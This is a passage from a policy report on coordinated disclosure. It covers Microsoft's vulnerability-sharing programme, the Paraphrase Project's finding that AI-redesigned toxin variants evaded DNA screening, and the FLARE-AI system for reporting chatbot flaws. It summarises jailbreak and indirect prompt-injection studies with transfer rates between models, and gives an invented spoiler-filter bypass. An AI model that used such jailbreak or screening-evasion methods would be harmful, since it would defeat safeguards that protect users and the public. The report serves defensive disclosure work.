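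The Wire China also describes a massive global campaign on the day before the patch, but Microsoft and Check Point describe only attempts that day. The wave of attacks that drew public attention came more than a week later, when technical details were public and attackers could study the incomplete patch. A MAPP leak could explain the first attempts, but most of the 400 breaches could have happened without one.

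Even the first attempts have other possible explanations. The attackers could have found the flaw on their own, or heard about it from someone connected with the contest or with Microsoft. They may have started looking simply because they heard that somebody had broken into SharePoint in Berlin. When Microsoft announced in August that it had restricted the programme, its spokesman David Cuddy didn't comment on the investigation's findings and mentioned only "multiple working theories on the cause."

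Data on many flaws would be better evidence of leaks than a single case, which can't show a pattern. Microsoft could compare how often attackers exploit a flaw in the days after it notifies members with how often they do so in the weeks before. A sharp rise after the notices, month after month, would be hard to explain by independent discovery.

### China's reporting rule

Suspicion falls on the Chinese members partly because of a rule that took effect on 1 September 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021), explains that companies must report vulnerabilities in their software or hardware products to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule only encourages other organisations to report. It also bars anyone who looks for vulnerabilities from sharing undisclosed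 ones with anyone overseas except the product's provider. A Chinese member could therefore tell Microsoft, but not MAPP's other foreign members, about an undisclosed flaw in Windows.

On this reading, a Chinese security company that hears from Microsoft about a SharePoint flaw has no duty to report it, because SharePoint is Microsoft's product. Other accounts describe a broader duty. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that the duty also covers products a company uses. It cites the case of Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators punished for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software that Alibaba didn't own. If regulators enforce the rule that way, the narrower wording gives little protection to Microsoft, whose MAPP members include Alibaba.

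Microsoft's warnings could also reach the Chinese state through a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Twelve of the programme's 19 Chinese members supply the database, and ten of those are in its top tier, whose members must submit at least 20 vulnerabilities a year, including three critical ones. This quota gives them a reason to pass on what Microsoft tells them, even if the 2021 rule does not require it.

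Reports made under the 2021 rule can also reach China's intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry must share them with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security. It is less clear how much this has helped Chinese hackers. In 2022 Microsoft thought the rule had "likely" led Chinese groups to use more zero-days, but Cary and Del Rosso note that this assessment rested on less than a year of data. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that if other governments copied the rule, each would build up a store of unpatched flaws that adversaries could steal. The thefts from Mozilla and F5 show that this is a realistic worry.

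A confidentiality agreement offers weak protection when the law requires disclosure, because a company normally can't use a contract as an excuse for breaking the law where it operates. A provider that refuses to comply with the Chinese rule faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), and its managers can be fined personally. A company that breaks Microsoft's contract risks losing its membership of the programme, but only if Microsoft finds out, and a report to a ministry leaves no public evidence of the breach.

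The rule remains in force, according to a legal guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

### A description in place of a proof of concept

In July 2025 Microsoft cut back what it sends to programme members in countries that make companies report vulnerabilities to the government, a change it announced on 20 August. Instead of proof-of-concept code, these members would get "a more general written description", and they would get it when the patches came out rather than beforehand.

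Microsoft's current terms, which are undated, are slightly more generous. They give these members general information six hours before the patches are released, but still no proof of concept. Microsoft has not expelled the Chinese companies as a group, and its membership list still includes at least ten of the 19.

The change makes it harder for these members to protect their customers. A signature writer has to predict what an attack will look like, and a proof of concept is a quick way to check the prediction. Without it, the writer must build a test or release the signature unchecked, and a poor signature may miss the attack or block harmless traffic. Testing also takes time, and in 2013 Microsoft lengthened the notice to three business days so that members could prepare and test their signatures, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013).

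AI has probably made the missing proof of concept less important. The Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues suggest that a security company with a strong model could often build its own test soon after the patches appear. But attackers can start at the same time, and MAPP was meant to let defenders start first.

For the same reason, delaying the notice probably prevents more misuse than removing the code. A leaked description is most useful to an attacker before the patch is out, when nobody else knows where to look. SharePoint customers run the software on their own servers, so an attacker can get a copy and search it for the flaw. The previous section's example of an AI agent writing an exploit from a vague hint suggests that even six hours may sometimes be enough.

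The restriction mostly hurts people who use Chinese security products. Many of them are in China, which accounts for less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue, but members such as NSFOCUS and Venustech also have large businesses abroad. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote *Sleight of hand*, called the restriction a "fantastic change". Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, argued shortly before the announcement that keeping Chinese members gives the United States a better view of what China can do. Microsoft keeps some of that benefit by restricting these companies rather than expelling them.

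### Vetting, group size and expulsion

Microsoft vets applicants mainly on what they do, but their connections can matter just as much. One member, Legendsec, is a subsidiary of Qi An Xin, which owns 13% of i-Soon, a Chinese hack-for-hire company. Legendsec could comply with a ban on selling attack tools even if its parent has an interest in them. Other warning signs are less useful. For example, former hackers founded NSFOCUS, but security companies everywhere hire former hackers for their skills. Asking applicants about their legal duties to report flaws is a better test, since even an honest company may have to comply.

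If MAPP had 100 members throughout its first 17 years, or 1,700 member-years, its one confirmed leak implies roughly a 6% chance each year that at least one member leaks. Counting the three suspected leakers as well (two for Exchange and one for SharePoint) raises this to 21%. A group of five companies with the same leak rates per member would have a yearly chance of between 0.3% and 1.2%. This gives some support for keeping a group small, as the Frontier Model Forum does. It also makes the 7% chance per document in the first section's worked example look pessimistic.

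These estimates could be far too low, because they include only leaks that somebody noticed. They also treat each member's behaviour as independent, but nineteen companies under the same government could all face the same official demand. Removing half of them might hardly reduce the danger, while removing half of a group of unrelated companies would reduce it considerably.

Replacing code with a description can also make a leak harder to trace. A sender can give each member a slightly different proof of concept and see which version leaks. This works less well with a general description, because a recipient can reword it or just tell someone which product to examine. If the only sign of a leak is an attack, the sender must also work out whether the attacker needed the shared information.

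Expulsion works as a punishment only if a company values its membership and gets caught. Microsoft removed DPTech in 2012, but suspicions of leaks arose again later. Expulsion also has little effect on a government that obtains the information through a member, because the company bears the penalty and its customers lose protection. Experts told The Wire China that Microsoft has limited power to punish leakers by itself, and that a lasting remedy would probably need action from the US government. Microsoft has also removed members for reasons unrelated to leaks. It removed Huawei and Qihoo 360 in 2019 and 2020 after the United States imposed export controls on them.

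## The Paraphrase Project: a biosecurity red-team finding released in tiers

The restrictions in Microsoft's early-warning programme mainly keep the details of a flaw from spreading until the patch comes out. The Paraphrase Project, which Microsoft researchers started in 2023, produced a red-team finding that stayed hazardous after the fix. The researchers sorted their material by how much it could help someone do harm, published the safer part, and gave the rest to an outside organisation that decides who may see it.

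The finding concerned companies that make DNA to order. A scientist who has designed a protein on a computer usually buys the DNA that encodes it from one of these companies. The company checks who the customer is and runs software that compares the order with known sequences from toxins and pathogens. AI protein-design tools weaken the sequence check because they can change a protein's sequence greatly while keeping its shape similar, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. The team compared this to paraphrasing a sentence.

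### What the researchers tested

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available design tools to generate thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which did not flag them, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

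The team then expanded the test to 72 proteins, its members explain in a Microsoft Research podcast. Sixty-two were toxins, most of them under export controls, and ten were viral proteins. The test used more than 75,000 variants, about 1,000 per protein, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers tested four screening tools and published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

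Before the patch, detection varied widely between tools, and in some cases the software flagged almost none of the variants that seemed most likely to work. After the patch, it flagged 97% of them, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026), a review by researchers who had no part in the project.

The team did all of this work on computers and made none of the proteins. They used another program to predict each variant's shape and judge whether it might still work, so the 97% is the share the software caught among variants predicted to be likely to work. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a later laboratory study by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Its results suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough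 to make a protein that still works and gets past the updated software. The original danger may therefore have been smaller than the computer results implied, although design tools keep improving.

### Two years from discovery to publication

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the weakness and tell a few people at the workshop |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Screening providers and the team work on a fix in confidence |
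| About July 2024 | DNA companies around the world receive the details and the patch |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint that leaves out sensitive material |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study, with more detail |

At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, read the first write-up and told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a response team modelled on those that handle coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

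The team still had to decide whom it could safely tell. According to Jake Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, the team thought that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included, since secrecy would gain little. In the first section's worked example, this amounts to setting r, the chance that the person would have found the flaw anyway, close to 1. That is probably too high for some of these people, because a scientist who could run the experiment in an afternoon may never think of doing so. Telling that scientist creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

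Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had an initial patch within a week or two. The confidential phase lasted ten months because the team then had to check whether a fix that worked for ricin also worked for other proteins. Around July 2024, the team presented the flaw, the patch and directions to the updated software to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. The consortium's chair, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, was on the research team, which presumably helped with the disclosure.

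Deciding what to publish took longer than fixing the software. By Wittmann's account, the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered flu, for example, could be catastrophic. Others thought nobody could build defences without it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, left out a lot of material that the team later restored.

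According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. In the podcast's milder account, the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. Horvitz was not surprised, because the team was trying to stop malicious people from reproducing the work.

### The tiers and the gatekeeper

The solution was managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. For each piece of information, the team asked what harm somebody could do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk. Maple and colleagues used a similar test for jailbreaks. It allowed the team to publish more than it had in the preprint, and it left three sets of material that seemed too risky to release openly. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at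 IBBIS and a co-author of the study, lists them in rising order of concern:

| Withheld material | Use to a defender | Help to someone planning harm |
|---|---|---|
| The variant sequences | Testing screening software | Saves setting up the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Finding and closing gaps | Shows which designs got through |
| The code | Reproducing the study or building better screening | Supplies the whole process ready-made |

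The 97% detection rate helps explain why the record of which sequences were flagged is more sensitive than the sequences alone. If the software misses 3% of variants, someone who ordered them at random would have about 32 flagged for each one that got through, giving the company many chances to notice. Someone with the record could order only the variants that the software misses. Other red-team findings carry the same risk. A list of a thousand jailbreak attempts is much less dangerous without the column showing which ones worked, but a developer needs that column to decide what to fix first.

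Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out the terms of access. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved users sign an agreement that is tailored to the material they want and includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian says that most people with a recognisable affiliation and a reason for asking should get access, and that those without an affiliation can explain why they have none. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

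The scheme also has three provisions for the long term:

- IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides.
- If IBBIS has to close, a trusted organisation will take over the material.
- An endowment from Microsoft pays for storage and review indefinitely, on the model of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI.

Microsoft does not explain how anyone will judge whether the risk has subsided, and the answer probably differs between the tiers. The record of what the old software missed loses most of its value to an attacker once every company has updated, but the record of what the new software still misses stays dangerous until better software replaces it. The code may become safe to release before either record, because newer public tools will surpass it. Diggans pointed out in October 2025 that the tools in the study were already two years old, and wanted someone to repeat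 the exercise every six months.

The succession plan and the endowment address a need most failure analyses share, for someone to guard restricted material and answer requests long after its authors have moved on. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a small, unnamed organisation whose project closely matches this one. It expected to spend staff time checking every applicant and possibly pay legal fees for the agreements, and it had to consider export controls. A company that produces hundreds of red-team findings a year could not set up an endowment for each, so it would need a shared archive, despite the risk of theft.

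Microsoft described the scheme when it opened, so its accounts contain no figures for requests granted or refused. Those figures would be useful only alongside the reasons for refusal. If IBBIS approves nearly everyone, its checks could be weak, or it could be that only suitable people apply.

### Checking the results

Restricting access to a study makes it harder to reproduce. According to Carter and Butchello, most scientific journals and many funders require authors to share their data and tools openly. Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

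The arrangement allows approved scientists to repeat the study, and everyone else has to rely on them. This is better than omitting the dangerous results altogether, which is the usual alternative. Khan and Thorat mention a team that tested BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, and published the program's false alarms but not the dangerous sequences it had missed. Readers of that study have nobody to ask for the withheld results.

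The non-disclosure terms could still prevent a scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted data from publishing the evidence for it, depending on how IBBIS has worded the agreement. IBBIS also has a stake in the study, since one of its staff co-wrote it and Microsoft endowed the access programme. The expert committee is a safeguard only if its members are independent of both IBBIS and Microsoft.

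Gatekeeping can also be unfair to applicants. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Letting applicants explain a missing affiliation should help, although a reviewer still has to believe the explanation. Identity checks also reveal little about intent. Khan and Thorat note that legitimate scientists frequently carry out research that others could misuse, so an applicant with real credentials may still have a dangerous plan.

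Carter and Butchello suggest reducing both problems for AI tools by letting people use a tool on its owner's computers instead of giving them a copy. At the second-highest of their four risk levels, users of a hosted version only have to be identifiable and legitimate, while anyone who wants the full model must also have a reason. The same idea could work for red-team findings. A DNA company could submit its screening software to IBBIS, which would run the restricted variants through it and return a score. The company would learn whether it had a problem without receiving anything dangerous, and only companies with poor scores would need to see examples.

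### Rebuilding the withheld part

A determined reader might not need IBBIS. The design tools are public, the paper explains the general approach, and Beal's reasoning assumes that some people could repeat the experiment in hours. The restrictions do almost nothing to stop those people and mainly slow down people with less skill, whom Shevlane and Dafoe would place in or below their "Goldilocks zone".

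That group may be shrinking, because AI agents have become much better at assembling software from public parts since the team made its decisions between 2023 and 2025. An experiment like the one by Pu and colleagues on Linux patches could measure how much protection the withheld biological material provides. It would have to use harmless proteins, as Ikonomova and colleagues did, because otherwise it would recreate the hazard.

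Even a complete reconstruction would only produce designs on a computer. Alexanian points out that a biological threat can't hurt anyone until somebody physically produces it, which gives defenders another chance to stop it. Software exploits and jailbreaks work as soon as someone runs them. Preventing harm therefore depends more on withholding a prompt from a red-team report than on withholding a protein sequence.

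### The limits of the patch

The patch left a small share of variants undetected, and it helps only where companies use it. Screening is largely voluntary, and Khan and Thorat describe its adoption as uneven across companies and countries. They also cite an experiment in which the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's team, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for DNA from ricin and the 1918 influenza virus. Most of the suppliers delivered, including members of the consortium, so a customer may not need AI-designed variants to get past the checks. The consortium responded to the experiment by saying that the system had worked as intended.

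The team's follow-up tested whether a customer could get around screening by ordering a gene in short pieces, which are harder for software to recognise. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) divided 5,505 sequences from the earlier study into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through the four patched tools. Without further changes, two of the tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A 2024 US government framework called for detection at 200 nucleotides and recommended 50 by October 2026. The other two tools did worse, one because it missed too much and the other because it raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both improved.

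This is good news about the patch, because it shows that cutting up a detectable sequence usually doesn't hide it. But the researchers only used variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length, so the results don't show how the tools handle pieces of variants that the patch missed.

Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, because it depends on some resemblance to known dangerous sequences. Software that predicts what a sequence does would be more robust, but they report that none is ready for use. AI developers have the same choice. They can block known jailbreaks and close variants, which is relatively easy, or try to recognise a harmful request whatever its wording.

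The follow-up also shows how hard it is to separate details that help fix a weakness from details that help exploit it. Its results identify the tools only by number, which avoids telling an attacker which company has the weaker software. But a DNA company choosing a tool needs the same information, and Wittmann and colleagues describe the differences between tools as a risk for such companies. They placed the detailed data with IBBIS, so the scheme has now been useful for a second study, though one by largely the same team.

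### Ending the embargo

The project team kept its finding confidential for about nine months before telling the wider industry, and published the full paper roughly 15 months after that. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) offer a standard for judging such delays in *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Their paper is mainly about AI models that developers hold back before release, but it cites the project's *Science* study as evidence that an early warning can strengthen defences.

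In their view, an embargo should begin with a written account of the specific capability that caused concern, the outside groups invited to evaluate it, the evidence needed to end the embargo and the authority that will decide. It should end when defenders have completed a defined task, such as updating their screening. They consider the 30 days in the US government's voluntary scheme for early access to AI models too arbitrary for biology. They also want public-health agencies, independent auditors and institutions outside the developer's own country to have access, and the developer to publish its methods and overall findings afterwards. Without such rules, they warn, a company can come to use an embargo to protect its market position or avoid liability.

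The first nine months of the Paraphrase Project meet much of this standard. The concern was specific, the team worked with people who could fix it, and the wait ended when a patch was ready. The next 15 months are harder to defend. The companies already had the fix, and the remaining question was how much to tell everyone else. No outside authority had a duty to decide this, and the experts the team consulted disagreed. For the first five of those months, scientists who might have improved the screening had nothing to work from, and after that they had only the preprint.

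The journal's reviewers eventually pushed the team to release more, which they could do because the team wanted to publish in *Science*. An AI company that posts red-team findings on its own website has no such reviewers. If its embargo ends only when the work is complete, the company could wait indefinitely. Setting a fixed date to reconsider the embargo, and having an outside body decide on any extension, would reduce that risk without forcing the company to publish before a fix exists.

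## Reporting one flaw to many developers: the FLARE-AI system

The Paraphrase Project could reach most of the companies it needed through one industry group, but someone who finds a weakness in a chatbot usually has no such group to go through. If other chatbots share the weakness, the finder has to work out which companies to tell and fill in a different form for each. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a responsible researcher might want to tell a dozen organisations, and that the forms could take a day or more. They helped create FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released on 1 July 2026 that lets anyone write one report and send it to everyone who should see it.

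### How often flaws transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) was an early demonstration that one flaw can affect several developers' models. The researchers used two open-weight models to generate text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same text worked over 85% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). The researchers told the companies first, then published in full because they thought any dedicated team would discover the technique. They expected the printed examples to stop working but were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

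Newer models still share flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers. The contestants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read during a task. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B.

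Attacks that beat strong models transferred best. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that beat Qwen worked on Opus. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may inflate these rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier competition on 22 models. One reusable template from that competition worked for 33% to 58% of the harmful behaviours tested on five models from Google, Cohere and Meta.

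*JailBound* (November 2026) reports that prompts developed on a mid-sized Alibaba model worked 24% to 57% of the time on ten other models from Alibaba and Meta. The rates were lowest on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A flaw therefore probably concerns nearly all developers if it is found in the most robust model, but may concern only some if it is found in a weak one.

One reason jailbreaks can transfer between models is that the models can resemble each other internally. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that those with similar internal representations of text tended to fall for the same jailbreaks. No highly similar pair had low transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had high transfer. Knowing which models are similar could help a researcher decide whom to warn, but an outsider can't measure this for models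 that run only on their developers' computers.

### Twelve developers instead of one

When a flaw transfers between companies' models, a report of it is more valuable and a leak is more harmful. Suppose each developer has a 7% chance of leaking a report, as in the first section's worked example. If a flaw affects one company and the finder tells only that company, there is a 7% chance of a leak that endangers its users. If the flaw affects twelve companies of the same size and the finder tells them all, there is a 58% chance of a leak that endangers the users of all twelve. The benefit is twelve times as large, but the expected harm is about 100 times as large. The added risk is still a poor reason to leave out a company that can fix the flaw, because its users would stay exposed to leaks from the other eleven.

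Companies can get very different amounts of warning about the same flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies coordinate disclosure, described two jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One affected services from eight companies and the other affected services from seven, with almost identical prompts working on each service. The center's public record shows that five companies received notice on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. The center published its report on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

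Of the seven companies listed in the record, only DeepSeek has a statement there. It considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture. The other six may still have acted, since the Center also reports that various vendors changed their services.

### The survey and the form

*FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and identified five problems:

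- Researchers often don't know where to report or what will happen afterwards. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
- The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them differently.
- The forms have between seven and 53 fields, yet most omit details developers need, such as whether the reporter used a website or another company's product.
- Recipients rarely pass reports to other affected companies.
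- Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess.

The FLARE-AI form begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30. This length is a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and developers, who wanted detail.

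Most of the main fields help both sides:

| Field | Use to a developer | Use to an attacker | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's contact details | Asking questions | Very little | The fix |
| Time and session number | Finding the conversation in its own logs | Very little | The fix |
| Policy broken | Deciding whether the behaviour is a flaw | Very little | The fix |
| Model, version and access route | Finding the faulty product | Choosing a target | Both |
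| Type of flaw and description | Understanding the failure | Learning what to try | Both |
| Steps to reproduce and evidence files | Confirming the flaw and checking the repair | Copying the attack | Both |
| Success rate | Telling a repair from luck | Choosing reliable attacks | Both |
| Suspected cause | Fixing related failures | Inventing variants | Both |
| Severity and people affected | Setting priorities and warning users | Choosing flaws and victims | Both |
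| Publication plans | Setting a deadline | Learning how long the flaw will stay secret | Both |
| Access and resources an attack needs | Judging how likely attacks are | Planning one | An attacker |

A developer that keeps logs can use the session number to look up the whole conversation. The reporter may therefore not need to include the prompts, in which case anyone who steals the report gets the number but not the prompts. This works only for the company whose system the reporter tested. Other developers have no record of the conversation and need the prompts themselves, so a flaw that also affects their systems is harder to report safely.

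The description can also give rivals research knowledge. FLARE-AI's sample report describes the same finding as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which outsiders recovered part of a commercial model through its public interface. The sample's summary includes the internal dimensions of two OpenAI models. OpenAI already knows these figures, so a version for other developers could omit them without making the flaw harder to fix.

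### One report in two versions

In this invented example, a library's chatbot, Marlow, recommends detective novels and must not reveal the murderer. A reader finds a way around this rule, and the same method works on three other companies' chatbots.

| Field | Full version, for the four developers | Limited version, for a public database |
|---|---|---|
| System | Marlow 2.1 on the library website, and three named rivals | Several book-recommendation chatbots |
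| Time and session | 4 May, 10:12, session 0417 | May |
| Description | Names the murderer when asked for a dinner seating plan with the guilty guest at the head of the table | Reveals endings in response to an indirect request |
| Steps to reproduce | The exact request and the 20 novels tried | Withheld |
| Success rate | 17 of 20 novels | More than half |
| Suspected cause | The filter looks for plot summaries and ignores lists of names | Withheld |
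| Severity | Low: spoiled novels | Low: spoiled novels |
| Publication plans | Limited version after 30 days | No further detail planned |

A fifth developer who reads the limited version learns to test indirect requests, but may try riddles and quizzes without thinking of seating plans. An attacker who reads it may miss them too. The words "indirect request" are both the most useful and the most dangerous part of this version. Removing them would leave only the fact that chatbots sometimes reveal endings, which would hardly help anyone.

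The limited version also hides which chatbots fail, so library customers can't avoid them. For a low-severity flaw like this, the database could reasonably name the products once their developers have had time to respond.

A common severity scale would make such decisions more consistent. Anthropic is developing one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover, according to Quartz (2026). Developers could share a jailbreak in full with many recipients if it is easy to discover and unlocks little capability.

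### Sending and storing the copies

When the reporter completes the form, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers. For example, it suggests the developer of any model the reporter names, and a coordinator such as CERT for a security flaw. The reporter can change the selection, or download the report and send it privately. The system is designed to send full technical detail to developers but only public information to incident databases. At launch, it delivered reports automatically to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part.

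The tool also produces a structured file that other computer systems can read, with the original report embedded in it. Anyone preparing a limited version must therefore remove sensitive details from both the visible fields and the embedded report.

By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its server, so breaking into it shouldn't yield an archive like the one Mozilla lost, but the recipients still keep copies. Testing by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying reports of AI flaws, gives an idea of how useful such an archive could be to an attacker. When 0DIN tried its stored jailbreaks on successive Anthropic models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. A stolen archive would have been much less useful against Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, though some of the jailbreaks would still have worked.

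Dziemian and colleagues shared their attacks more narrowly. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while British and American government institutes received all of them. The researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, which was a sensible way to use transfer tests. The weakness is that attacks on Opus 4.5 went only to Anthropic and the institutes, although other developers' models were more vulnerable to many of them, so those developers depend on Anthropic or the institutes to warn them.

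### Evidence that is illegal to possess

Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even when an AI model generated it, so attaching an example to a report could put both sender and recipients at legal risk. FLARE-AI therefore asks about such material in its first step, blocks the standard submission if the answer is yes, and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Categories such as "harms to children" also trigger this guidance, because reporters may describe the problem in other ways.

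Child-safety experts consulted on the design suggested a second route. The reporter would give the evidence to an authority such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and send FLARE-AI a separate report with no prompts or images. Some wanted no free text either, just the name of the model and a note that someone had flagged a risk. FLARE-AI would then be able to point the developer to the model without distributing anything illegal. Blocking the report is safer for FLARE-AI and its users, but the developer may then learn of the problem later or not at all.

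### Protection for outside researchers

Developers have commercial reasons to keep flaws quiet, since publicity is embarrassing and warning other developers helps competitors. An outsider can tell every affected company and publish the flaw if the companies do nothing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that outside evaluators submit standardised flaw reports and that developers set up programmes to coordinate the response to flaws that transfer between systems. It also called for developers to offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith research.

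HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to relax some terms of service and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). Each company's promise covers only systems it owns or controls, so a researcher who wants to prove that a flaw affects twelve developers may need twelve promises. Researchers can instead warn companies without testing their systems. The *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* team sent advance copies of the paper to every potentially affected party, including those where it couldn't confirm that the attack worked.

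*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the research-protection group Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten US state bills it examined. Reporting anonymously offers researchers some protection, but it is becoming harder. Anthropic's HackerOne form was one of the three in the survey that accepted anonymous reports. HackerOne has since begun requiring researchers to verify their identities before they submit anything (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*), so the form may no longer accept them.

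Companies want such checks partly because AI has made worthless reports easy to produce. After a flood of reports, Apple limited how many each researcher could submit, and the limit stopped an Italian startup from reporting a serious macOS flaw, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. FLARE-AI could make the flood worse, because one click could send a bad report to a dozen companies. A coordinator that checked reports before forwarding them would save the companies work, but it would also delay urgent warnings and hold another copy of each report.

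### Limiting the recipients

Researchers have no common rule about whom to tell when they find a flaw. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, found that some researchers release their code openly and others withhold it for a time. It advises researchers to consider contacting a company first when an attack transfers to that company's deployed models. An exchange open only to member companies limits the number of copies of a report, but outsiders can share a finding with it only through a member.

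The nonprofit evaluator Transluce sets out a more detailed rule in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026. It generally tells affected developers about security flaws first and publishes within 60 days, unless it agrees a longer period with a developer working on a fix. It may also warn others whose systems could share the flaw, and give developers more detail than the public. It may refuse advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. The possibility of refusal gives companies a reason to treat researchers fairly, but withholding notice puts their users at risk if the flaw is serious.

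Transluce may also withhold dangerous details when patching a system isn't feasible, especially if it is an open-weight model. If eight companies fix a shared flaw but four open-weight models still have it, the full report is still dangerous after the 60 days end.

The danger of leaking a flaw in an open-weight model depends on the attack. Someone who wants harmful answers from the model can often retrain a copy to stop refusing, so a leaked jailbreak adds little. A leaked method for hiding instructions in an email is more useful to an attacker, because the target is an agent that someone else runs and the attacker can't retrain. The businesses running those agents need the warning as much as the developer does, since they can filter what the agent reads or replace the model. Transluce's policy partly addresses this by letting it notify platforms that host an affected model, but nobody has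 a complete list of the businesses that have downloaded one.

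## Industry exchanges: the Frontier Model Forum agreement and the SAFE proposal

Developers can also exchange warnings under a contract that limits who receives them and what recipients may do with them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed such an agreement in March 2025. In August 2026 a much larger alliance of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of AI agents breaking into systems or nearly doing so.

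### The Forum's controls

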